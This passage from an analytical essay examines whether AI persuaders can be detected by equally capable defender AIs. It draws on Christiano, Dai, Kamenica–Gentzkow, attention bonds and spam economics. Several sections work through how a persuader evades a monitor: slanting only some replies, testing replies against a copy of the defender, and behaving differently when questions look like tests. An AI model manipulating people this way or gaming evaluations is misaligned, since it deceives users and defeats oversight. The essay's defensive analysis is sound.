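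Suppose the attacker sends the most slanted of ten drafts each time, and each draft would shift the reader by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The chosen draft will shift the reader by about 1.54 on average. About 6% of unselected replies would shift the reader at least that much, so one such reply is unremarkable. Over twenty replies, the attacker's shifts add up to about 31. The total for twenty unselected replies would average zero with a standard deviation of only about 4.5 (the square root of 20), so the attacker's total is almost seven standard deviations above average. Four replies are enough to reach three standard deviations, which an honest conversation would exceed only about once in 1,000 tries. Christiano accordingly expects a defender to be unsure at first and to notice the pattern after a few instances.

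An attacker can delay detection by choosing less aggressively. The same arithmetic gives these figures for a defender that raises the alarm when the total reaches three times the normal spread:

| How the attacker chooses | Average shift per reply | Replies before the alarm | Total shift by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of ten drafts | 1.54 | 4 | 6 |
| Best of three | 0.85 | 13 | 11 |
| Best of two | 0.56 | 28 | 16 |
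| Best of two, but only in every tenth reply | 0.06 | about 2,800 | about 160 |

The gentlest attacker moves the reader furthest before anyone notices. Over 2,800 replies, the reader might easily have drifted 50 points in either direction anyway, but a 160-point shift is still large. The calculation assumes the shifts last, but experiments on AI persuasion suggest that most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months. For people who deliberate together for years, a slight, steady slant could still be more dangerous than an aggressive campaign.

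All these figures assume that the defender knows what unselected replies would do. If the better arguments favor the attacker's conclusion, an honest discussion could also shift the reader by 1.54 per reply and reach 31 after twenty replies. Christiano accepts this. The defender can tell which of two replies shifts the reader more, but it can't tell whether the attacker selected a slanted reply or sound reasoning leads to the same conclusion, because only the attacker saw the drafts it rejected.

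The defender could partly make up for this by writing drafts of its own. It could write ten replies that a sincere person with the same views might have sent, then rank the actual reply among them by how hard each one pushes. An honest reply would rank first about one time in 11. A reply that the attacker had picked as the best of its own ten would rank first half the time. Over twenty replies, an honest speaker would rank first about twice and the attacker about ten times. This works even if good arguments favor one side, as long as the defender can predict what a sincere speaker would say.

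An equally capable defender can't always recognize manipulation. Christiano concludes that this problem arises only when the right answer depends on things that other people know and the defender does not, or when the user deliberately leaves the question to a process that includes other people. Those conditions may be common on moral questions. If the teacher's correspondent lived through a famine, he might tell her things her adviser would never have predicted, and they might be the best reasons she ever hears for changing her will. Christiano adds that an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't, which makes it harder for the defender to use those people's opinions as a check.

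The ranking test would also flag an honest philosopher who writes ten versions of a paragraph and keeps the most convincing one.

### Allowing for selection

An adviser that suspects selection can still learn from the argument. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a biased researcher who chooses which data to show an evaluator. In their model, selection that the evaluator expects can make the data more or less informative, depending on how the random errors are distributed. Selection helps when the errors follow a bell curve. The highest of ten measurements is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, but its error varies by only about 0.59, compared with 1 for a single measurement. An evaluator who subtracts 1.54 therefore gets closer to the truth, on average, than one who sees a single random measurement. An evaluator who doesn't know about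 the selection will overestimate by 1.54 on average.

People don't seem to make this correction well. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes a laboratory test of the theory in which some participants played the researcher and others the evaluator. The researchers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample. An adviser that made the correction for its user could help her without judging the argument itself. But it would need to know how many drafts the sender had tried, which the sender has good reason to hide.

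A reader who knows that what she sees may have been selected, but can't judge it, may reject much that would benefit her. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example. A proposer privately sees eight possible policies and offers one of them to a responder. Each policy is worth a random amount *x* to the proposer, averaging 1, and 2 − *x* to the responder, so a policy picked at random would benefit both sides 86% of the time. The responder has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate the offer.

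If the responder accepted every offer she couldn't evaluate, the proposer would too often offer whatever suited him best, and she would lose on average. If she rejected them all, he would offer only policies that were good for her too, and she would be wrong to reject them. In the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84% of the time. The responder still accepts only about 17% of the offers she can't evaluate, and only 34% of offers overall.

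More options make this worse. With three or fewer, she can safely accept offers she can't evaluate. As the number grows, the share of offers that are good for her approaches 100%, but the share she accepts falls toward 25%, as she comes to accept only those she can evaluate. An honest charity that could have sent any of 4,000 letters faces the same distrust, even if it chose fairly.

In the example, picking one of the eight policies at random would raise the proposer's average gain from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03. Ali and colleagues also show that both sides can gain when the responder is more likely to be able to evaluate the offer, because the responder then accepts more good offers. A capable adviser could therefore be valuable even if it never caught a manipulator, because it would let its user accept good arguments that she would otherwise have to distrust.

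### Errors that neither side can detect

Dai's most serious objection concerns errors that nobody knows how to find. An attacker might convince someone of a false philosophical claim that neither she nor her AI can recognize as false. To recognize it, they might need to have solved *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophy is and which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in it.

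Under the parity argument, the defender knows as much as the attacker about a message's effects, but may not know whether its conclusion is true. The attacker only needs to know that the letter moves the teacher toward leaving her house to the trust, not whether that would be a mistake. An equally capable adviser can predict the same effect and may be just as unable to tell whether leaving the house to the trust would be a mistake. The sentence Dai asked for might then be: "This letter will probably move you 12 points, and I can't tell whether its argument is sound." That would be honest and somewhat useful, but the adviser would have to say the same about an important new argument that it didn't know how to assess. In Christiano's simple case, *X″* would not move in response to such an argument, however good it was. Dai worried that filters of this kind could end up steering moral progress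 themselves.

In another discussion, Dai asked how to train an AI to distinguish philosophy optimized for persuasion from sound philosophy that happens to be very persuasive. The person he was debating suggested that the AI could warn its user that the letter looked one-sided and that other possible letters would have convinced her of the opposite, then ask whether she still wanted to read this one. Dai replied that an AI could give this warning about almost anything, because bad counterarguments can persuade people too. He added that it wouldn't be safe for her to read the counterarguments her AI had found, either.

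A more informative warning might include how many drafts the AI needed to find a convincing case for each answer. If it needed five for one answer and 5,000 for the other, that would be some evidence for the first. But this works only if true conclusions are easier to argue for. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, GPT-4o was clearly better at arguing for the truth than against it only when it had to be accurate. Philosophers have no comparable way to check which premises are accurate.

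In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts and discussions, Dai later wrote that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks this could take at least several decades, judging by how slowly human philosophers have progressed in similar fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics. He gives this timeline as one reason for a long pause in AI development. AI systems might work faster, but people would then have to decide whether to believe the philosophy those systems produced.

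In reply to the original objection, Christiano said he had been thinking about people who are attacked while going about their ordinary business. Dai was describing people who have to rely on one another to answer hard moral questions, because none of them can find the answer alone, while some of them sabotage the process. For that situation, Christiano suggested telling the AI not to treat untrusted material as evidence about what is good. He also hoped that people would put off most moral deliberation until a safer time. He did not defend the parity argument as a complete answer for a society engaged in a long reflection, where people would be doing what Dai described.

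### A defender that is slightly behind

The parity argument also requires the defender to be as capable as the attacker, and Christiano says that otherwise the two of them would have to reopen questions they had set aside. In the example with ten drafts per reply, suppose that the attacker predicts each draft's effect on the reader perfectly, while the defender's predictions have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true effects. If the attacker doesn't take the defender into account, the defender still reaches the same level of suspicion, but needs about 15 replies instead of the four it needs at full parity.

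The gap matters far more if the attacker can run a copy of the defender, because it can then choose the reply whose effect most exceeds what the defender would predict. These replies will look ordinary to the defender however long the conversation lasts, but they will still move the reader by 1.33 on average, only 13% less than before. If the correlation were 0.9, the attacker would have to give up 56% of its effect to stay hidden, and at 0.99 it would have to give up 86%. So a defender that predicts nearly as well as the attacker still leaves a lot of room for manipulation if the attacker knows the defense well.

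The defender has some ways to compensate. An adviser that has worked with the teacher for five years may know her much better than any stranger's simulation does, and it can keep its model of her private so that nobody can test messages against it. But Christiano acknowledges that a defender has to protect every weak point while an attacker needs only one, as in computer security. He thinks the problem may be too hard for civilization to cope with, although he sees no reason why it should be especially hard in principle.

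A warning also has to be one that the person receiving it can judge. In Christiano's story, AI watchdogs explain which developments are dangerous, and for a while their warnings lead to real improvements. As the world becomes more complicated, people can no longer tell well-founded warnings from baseless ones. The auditors they have trained to be skeptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms anyone understands, while other auditors report that all is well. People eventually become numb to the warnings. The story concerns factories and weapons, but a person could lose the ability to judge warnings about arguments in the same way. If the teacher can't follow her adviser's reasons for distrusting a letter, she has no good way to choose between two persuasive AIs.

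### Steering a rational judge

A persuader would keep some influence even against an equally capable defender. Christiano's result is that the persuader can't predictably move the defending AI's estimate in one direction. But it may still be able to predict and change what someone does based on that estimate.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict and will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, while the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor's investigation revealed the truth in every case, the judge would convict 30%.

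The prosecutor can do better by choosing what to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order. By law, he must report the full result. His best investigation points toward either guilt or innocence. Out of 100 defendants, it points toward guilt for all 30 guilty ones and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the judge sees this finding, the probability of guilt is exactly 50%, and she convicts. She knows the other 40 defendants are innocent and acquits them. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

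She has made no error of reasoning. Her average belief in guilt is still 30%, as the equation in Christiano's case requires, because 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The prosecutor has obtained twice as many convictions as a complete investigation would produce by arranging for her belief to end up either at zero or just high enough to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can usually gain this way when the receiver has a limited set of actions and the sender has some information it would like to share.

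An adviser that knew everything the prosecutor knew when he designed the investigation would find no false belief to correct, and it would find the judge no worse off than before. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right 70% of the time. With the prosecutor's investigation, she correctly acquits 40 of every 100 defendants and correctly convicts 30, which is again 70%. A complete investigation would make her right every time, so the adviser would help most by suggesting that she ask for a different test or run one herself. If the Far Horizon Trust had paid for an evaluation that passed every good charity and many bad ones, the teacher's adviser could likewise recommend waiting for a stricter one.

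This result requires the prosecutor to commit to the design of the investigation before he knows how it will turn out, and the judge to be able to rely on the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where something close to this holds, such as medical trials that researchers must register in advance and schools with fixed grading policies. Such commitment is less plausible for a chatbot. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that AI advisers usually speak after they have seen the relevant facts and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. It therefore uses the older "cheap talk" model, in which an adviser can say anything without penalty and a rational listener allows for the adviser's bias.

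In that model, the listener can believe a biased adviser only if its advice is vague. Suppose the right answer lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the adviser always wants the listener to choose a slightly higher number than is best for her. If the difference is 0.01, the adviser can credibly tell her which of seven ranges the answer falls in. If it is 0.12, the adviser can credibly tell her only whether the answer is above or below 0.26.

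Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can never gain more without commitment than with it, so their prosecutor's gain is the most a persuader can achieve against a fully rational listener. This limit does not apply to people, who are not fully rational. An AI also cannot make itself trustworthy just by announcing a policy. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes a method in which an AI persuader states in the conversation how the information it gives depends on the facts, without any prior commitment. A defender would need to check that statement, perhaps by questioning the same model thousands of times about cases with known answers. The persuader could defeat the check by behaving differently when a question looked like a test.

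Linch counts selectively gathered evidence as a form of AI persuasion, even when all of it is true. Linch also argues that superhuman persuasion would not require special inputs that hijack people's thinking. The prosecutor's method requires only the power to decide which facts anyone will look for.

### Offers that are good for the listener

Binder is concerned about persuaders who honestly offer many people deals that benefit both sides, and argues that they can gain enormous power this way. Their listeners gain, whereas the judge was no better off for listening to the prosecutor, so a defender that looks for harm to its user has even less to find.

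He compares such a persuader to a financial market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell shares and profits from the difference between its two prices. It makes nothing tangible, but people pay it because it lets them trade when they want to. His main historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who turned the weak post of Democratic leader in the US Senate into a powerful one. The Senate assigned committee seats largely by seniority, which often gave senators seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. He also found out who needed campaign money or a particular vote, and arranged those deals. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they got what they wanted and knew he could withhold the next favor.

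An AI could keep track of far more people and search for far more trades. People would tell it more about themselves as it solved more of their problems, which would help it find better deals. Each person could be right to accept each offer, even if everyone would prefer that the AI not become so powerful.

Suppose an AI offers each of 1,000 people a deal worth $100 to them. Each accepted deal also gives the AI a little more influence, which costs each of the 1,000 people 50 cents. Whatever the others do, a person who accepts is $99.50 better off than if she had refused, so her adviser should tell her to accept. But if everyone accepts, each person gains $100 and loses $500. Each adviser correctly tells its user which choice is best for her, so this loss does not come from a lack of intelligence or information.

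Binder considers two remedies. Competing AIs might have to make better offers and keep less of the gain, and a guardian angel could compare the offers and negotiate for its user. He doubts that the competition would stay even, because the AI that found the best trades could use the money and influence to find better ones. The guardian angel could make sure the teacher got a good price. It could also tell her that she was helping to make the AI too powerful, but refusing alone would cost her $99.50 and change almost nothing. To prevent the larger loss, guardian angels would have to help many of their users refuse together.

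## Do costs, scale and limited attention favor the attacker or the defender?

A defender that can recognize manipulation may still lose if checking a message costs far more than sending one. But an attacker gains nothing from a message that nobody reads. Which problem matters more depends partly on how much each side spends.

### How the balance shifts as spending grows

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both increase their investment in the same proportion. One of their examples concerns flaws in a piece of software. Both sides search for flaws, and the attacker can use any that the defender has not found and fixed. If there are *N* flaws, and the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender *D*, each at random, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

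*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds two, the attacker expects 1.6 usable flaws, because the two sides will rarely find the same ones. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. More spending by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where armies leave gaps in the line until they are large enough to hold the whole border.

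The later, defensive phase depends on two main conditions: there must be few enough openings for a well-funded defender to cover them all, and covering an opening must close it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile attacks on a ship meet the first condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and the ship can't fill the sky with them. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.

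The defender also has to spend the money. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies this analysis to poorly protected organizations and points out that an attacker who invests something will have the advantage over a defender who invests nothing.

### Which way persuasion scales

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks that trick people for future research, but their conditions suggest that scams and moral arguments scale differently. A scammer needs the retired teacher to do one of a few things, such as send money, reveal a password or sign a document. Her adviser can put a check on each of them, for instance by calling her bank on a number the adviser already has, and the check works whatever story the scammer tells. Heavy spending on both sides should therefore eventually favor the defense against scams.

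Moral arguments look more like missiles. Nobody has a complete list of the bad arguments that might convince her, and recognizing one doesn't always stop it, because she may hear her adviser's objection and still find the argument moving. A simple formula that Garfinkel and Dafoe use for missiles shows what this would mean. Suppose an attacker sends her *A* letters and her adviser spreads *D* checks evenly across them. Each check has a probability *P* of stopping a manipulative letter, and a letter that gets past them all has a probability *Q* of persuading her. The expected number of successes is

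*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Suppose an attacker sends 100 letters and the defender runs three independent checks on each. If each check has a 50% chance (*P*) of stopping a letter, 12.5 letters get through on average. If each of those has a 2% chance (*Q*) of succeeding, the attacker expects 0.25 successes. If both sides spend ten times as much, the attacker expects 2.5.

However, the teacher can leave most of her mail unread. Suppose she reads 20 letters a month, however many she receives. If her adviser spends all 300 checks on those 20, each letter gets 15 checks, and a manipulative one has about one chance in 33,000 of getting past. If both sides spend more, the defense now gains, because she still reads only 20 letters and each gets more checks. This estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that the checks are independent. Fifteen checks by the same model would mostly miss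 the same manipulative letters.

Flooding her with letters can still do harm even if no bad argument ever convinces her, because she will miss good ones. If 980 of 1,000 letters are manipulative and she picks 20 at random each month, she will read an honest one about once every two and a half months.

An attacker who knows that the teacher reads little may spend the money on better letters instead of more of them. Simply writing more drafts to choose from brings quickly diminishing returns. If the Far Horizon Trust wrote 40,000 drafts instead of 4,000, its best letter's lead over the average draft would grow by only about a sixth. A more accurate simulation of the teacher might help much more.

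Limited attention therefore helps protect a person against persuasion by strangers. It does little against an AI assistant, a friend or a fellow deliberator she has already decided to listen to, because none of them needs to send many messages to reach her.

### The attacker's advantages

The attacker chooses whom to approach and when. A fundraiser can write to the teacher in the week after a funeral, while her adviser has to be ready every week. The attacker can also keep trying. If each letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, sending 1,000 letters gives a 63% chance that at least one works, and the failed letters cost almost nothing.

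Making a claim usually costs less than refuting it. Forethought's lowest estimate for rhetoric highlighting is a dollar per hour of reading. At that rate, checking a letter that takes ten minutes to read would cost about 17 cents, which is 170 times the cost of sending it if sending costs a tenth of a cent. Cheaper AI lowers both costs, but it won't necessarily narrow the gap between them.

If a defense is available to everyone, attackers can also test messages against it in private until one gets through. Spammers have done this for decades. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) cites internet providers that saw spammers respond to filter changes in as little as two hours.

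Finally, an attacker can reach a careful person through a careless one. If each of the teacher's 50 friends and relatives has a 5% chance of falling for a campaign, there is a 92% chance that at least one will, and she will then hear its argument from someone she trusts. Christiano, who made the parity argument, therefore thinks it would be unwise to trust people just because they are not clever enough to manipulate him. He expects the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future for a time, while others deliberate without them, and many to regain it later through states that still care about their welfare.

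### The defender's advantages

Readers' main advantage is control over which messages reach them. Christiano compares messages to bullets because strangers in a well-run society usually can't put either in front of someone's face. Online campaigns already struggle to get their messages in front of people. Tadepalli describes hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed anyone's mind, though this is only an impression.

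The teacher can also delay her decisions. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) notes that defenders of computer systems can slow an attack by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts. The teacher could decide to wait six months before making any change she wants to her will. The wait would cause her little inconvenience, and most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI might have faded by then.

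Her adviser can draw on years of information about her and on every earlier conversation. It might detect that six apparently unrelated correspondents this year have all led her toward the same bequest. An attacker can escape a bad record by adopting a new identity, but then has to start again as a stranger.

Users can also pool what they notice. If each reader has a 1% chance of recognizing and reporting a deceptive letter, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 300 readers will report it. Everyone else's adviser can then warn them. Attackers can weaken this defense by writing a different letter to each person, but fraudsters will still tend to ask for similar things and direct money to the same accounts. Letters meant only to change beliefs may not have even that in common. Attackers can also file false reports about honest speakers.

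### Making strangers put down a deposit

Christiano also wants to make failed attacks expensive. In his proposal, strangers who want him to read something would usually put down a deposit or accept legal liability for anything they do that he would judge harmful on reflection. Attackers would lose money even if Christiano's defenses detected a problem only afterwards, or only occasionally. A deposit could also work for anonymous senders, whom a court could not find to hold liable.

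Loder and colleagues had already analyzed a version of this for email, which they call an "attention bond". The recipient sets an amount of money that a sender must put up before she reads the message, unless she already knows the sender. After reading it, she decides whether to keep the money or return it. Sending is therefore much riskier for a spammer than for someone who expects her to welcome the message. Because senders know what their messages contain, they do much of the sorting that a filter would have to do by guesswork.

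Suppose a manipulative letter works on 2% of the people who read it, each success is worth $50 to the sender, and sending a letter costs a tenth of a cent. If everyone reads it, the sender makes 2% × $50 − $0.001, or $0.999, per letter. If recipients can later prove harm for 5% of the letters, the deposit that removes this profit is

$0.999 / 0.05 ≈ $20

The sender would then lose about a dollar per letter in deposits, as much as it earns. Ignoring strangers could also eliminate the sender's profit. If people read only one letter in 1,000, the sender earns a tenth of a cent per letter, which is what it costs to send. But they would miss 999 of every 1,000 honest letters, whereas deposits give people a reason to read more of them. If recipients wrongly kept one honest deposit in 200, an honest sender would lose an average of only 10 cents per letter.

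Raising attackers' costs may eventually let defenders spend less on other protection. In a model of computer security, *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) finds that as attacks become more expensive, the defender should at first spend more on finding flaws, because strong protection becomes worth buying, but can later spend less and still deter attackers. In one case, deterrence cost the defender 2.58 units when it could also invest in faster recovery and 3.40 when it could not. For the teacher, investing in recovery might mean regularly re-examining her recent changes of mind.

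### Where deposits fail

The $20 figure assumes that recipients can prove harm for 5% of all letters. Only 2% of letters succeed, so recipients would also have to catch many failed attempts. If they can prove harm only when a letter succeeds, and only in 5% of those cases, the sender forfeits one deposit in 1,000 and the deposit has to be about $1,000. The real rate could be lower, since people often fail to notice manipulation. It might be close to zero on moral questions, because the teacher, for example, would have to prove that she now cares too much about people who will live 1,000 years from now.

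Loder and colleagues would let recipients keep a sender's deposit for any reason, so nobody has to prove that a message was manipulative. But recipients could then also penalize senders whose messages were merely unwelcome. An abolitionist who wrote to slaveholders under this system would have lost nearly every deposit.

Deposits also do less to stop attackers who want something other than money. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that political senders can benefit from messages that are worth nothing to the recipient. In the example, a $20 deposit adds about $1 to the cost of each letter, and so about $50 to the cost of persuading each person. Campaigns already pay an estimated $100 per persuaded voter using traditional methods, so many could afford the extra $50. Deterring a government that valued each convert at $5,000 would require a $2,000 deposit.

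That price would exclude many honest people. Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, objected that even two dollars was a large part of a week's spending money for someone writing from an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. With a $20 deposit, anyone who wanted to put a new moral argument to 1,000 strangers at once would need $20,000, which a rich foundation could easily afford but most people could not. A charity could lend deposits to poor speakers, but it would then have to choose which of them deserved a hearing.

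Levine also expected new kinds of fraud. Scammers could lure people into writing to them and keep the deposits, or set up fake banks that vouched for money they would never pay. He thought that any payment system would need a reliable way to identify senders, and that once this existed, judging senders by their reputations would be simpler than charging them.

Another problem with selling attention is that a recipient can't set a sensible price for reading something that will change her values without her noticing. Loder and colleagues show that deposits can sometimes do more good overall than a perfect filter that blocks every message the recipient doesn't want. If reading an advertisement costs her $1 of annoyance and is worth $5 to the advertiser, a $2 payment leaves both better off, but the filter would block the advertisement. This reasoning works for advertisements because she knows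 roughly what reading them costs her.

### What spam and hacking suggest

Deposits never came into general use for email, and providers relied mainly on filters. Filters have trouble recognizing disguised words. Loder and colleagues cite an estimate that spammers could disguise "Viagra" in more than 600 billion billion ways. But spammers have to send many messages, so providers see the same campaign in many inboxes and can use a few people's reports to protect everyone else. Most people also agree about what counts as spam, but they agree much less about which moral arguments are worth reading, so a filter for moral arguments couldn't be based on a similar consensus.

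In cybersecurity, recent evidence increasingly favors attackers. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). His first reason is that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, while a defender's AI often has no way to check whether it has succeeded. His second is that defenders act on systems people are using, where a bad fix can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent, so a human has to approve each step.

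At that time, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates and nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. The same was true in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive said that Linux developers had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the attackers were faster and had lower costs but exploited no new kinds of weakness, and they mostly threatened organizations that had neglected basic precautions. On December 1, the NCSC warned of a further step up after two AI models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, as KBY Technologies reported in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

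This is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would predict if the big software makers were approaching the defensive phase while many of their customers were still in the offensive one. But a few months of reports can't establish that this is happening. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance and the Character of Cyber Conflict* (2025) argues that an overall verdict is unlikely to be very useful, because the balance can refer to spending, damage or several other things, and because the goal is to shift it toward defense whatever the verdict.

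Both of Chismon's reasons apply to persuasion. A persuader can count donations or survey answers, but the teacher's adviser has no comparable way to measure whether she has reasoned well, and its false alarms can lead her to reject a good argument. The benefit of training people against manipulation also often fades within weeks, whereas a fix for a software flaw protects everyone who installs it for as long as they use the program. The teacher does have one advantage over a computer, because she can find an argument convincing and not act on it for a year, while a computer may run malicious code as soon as it arrives.

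## Should people judge an argument by its content or by its source?

The teacher could go further than delaying her decision and decline to believe a letter even if she finds it convincing. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, defends this policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019.

When he was young, Alexander read books of pseudohistory, the best of them by Immanuel Velikovsky. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Several were nearly as gifted as Velikovsky, and all of them seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander decided that he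 was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone shows him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but won't change his mind.

### When a convincing argument is evidence

Alexander's justification is that if false claims come with arguments as convincing as those for true claims, being convinced tells him nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

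odds after = odds before × P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false)

Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary person arguing for it would convince her 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A convincing argument from that person is 8 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise her odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. An AI system that can argue for almost anything might convince her 99% of the time if the claim were true and 90% of the time if it were false. A convincing argument from the AI is only 1.1 times as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise her probability from 20% to about 22%, however impressive the letter is.

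She would learn more if the AI failed to convince her. A system that convinces people of 90% of false claims and 99% of true ones fails ten times as often when the claim is false, so an unconvincing letter from it should lower her probability that the claim is true to about 2%.

Usually she won't know what kind of sender she is dealing with. If there is a 10% chance that the sender is the AI, a convincing letter should leave her about 53% confident in its conclusion instead of 67%, and if the chance is 50%, only 31% confident. Honest strangers therefore lose much of their influence once optimized persuasion becomes common, even if she never receives any.

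Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests how the teacher could estimate her own ratio. If she finds five incompatible theories convincing, she knows that at least four of the arguments misled her. She could also ask an AI to argue for 50 obscure factual statements, half of them false, and count how many true and false ones she believed before seeing the answers. The result might be discouraging, because when Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories, it moved people about as far toward a theory as away from it.

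Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the unconventional historian is right, but the formula doesn't support going that far. A ratio of 1 only justifies staying at 20%, not dropping to zero. Under this policy, people also keep whatever they believed first. Alexander notes that in some circles, it is the belief that astrology doesn't work that sounds weird.

He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never learn to distrust arguments this way. They are more likely to become terrorists or to believe Velikovsky, but he thinks only they could discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong.

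### The case for content

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, argues for judging arguments by their content in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007). He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If they assert their claims without supporting them, a listener should trust the geologist far more. If both then give equally good technical arguments and their references check out, the listener should trust the geologist only slightly more, if at all.

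Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. At night there is a 9% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and it stays at 90% for someone who also knows that it is night. In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce evidence, and the evidence leads experts to believe the claim. An expert's belief is a sign that good evidence exists, and a listener who has all the evidence no longer needs the sign:

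P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

This works only if the listener can follow the argument, and Yudkowsky admits that authority never becomes completely irrelevant. An expert is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and may judge a step in the argument by intuitions that took thirty years to develop. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences who can understand them, and often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still defer too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that people who check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to pick the right authority.

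Optimized persuasion causes a different problem. In Yudkowsky's account, a good argument exists because the evidence exists. The Far Horizon Trust's letter also exists because the trust wanted to persuade the teacher. Yudkowsky uses dice to show why this matters. You normally can't infer anything about one die from another. But if you know that the two add up to seven and you learn that one shows a six, you can infer that the other shows a one. Similarly, either the truth of the claim or the skill of the sender could explain why the letter is convincing. If the teacher learns that the sender could have written an equally convincing letter for a false claim, truth becomes a less likely explanation. The source therefore remains relevant after she has read every word, unless she can verify each step and be sure that nothing is missing.

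Judging by source can also mislead, because people one distrusts are sometimes right. If the teacher mistakes an honest, ordinary arguer for an optimizer, she ends at 22% when she should be at 67%. A law student who commented on Alexander's essay described a case in which reputation was a bad guide. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory sterilization. The student found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for it. Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, two of the most admired justices in the court's history, voted to uphold it. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, whom the student considered wrong about everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so people who judged by content had no argument of his to consider. People who had learned to distrust clever arguments for drastic measures might have done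 better than those who followed either the arguments or the experts.

### The case for the source

The philosopher John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, without knowing those reasons or being able to understand them. Hardwig thinks it must be rational to believe the claim on that basis. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person can check only a little of what the society knows.

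Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups then searched millions of pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted to measure. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He says such accusations matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. But he thinks laypeople usually have no rational way to choose between experts who disagree.

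Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts.

| Evidence | How it can help | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The experts' arguments | One expert answers every objection and the other can't | Good debaters can sound better informed than they are |
| Agreement from other experts | Each independent opinion adds support | People who merely follow a leader add nothing |
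| Ratings and credentials | Other experts have approved this one's training | The raters may share the same mistakes |
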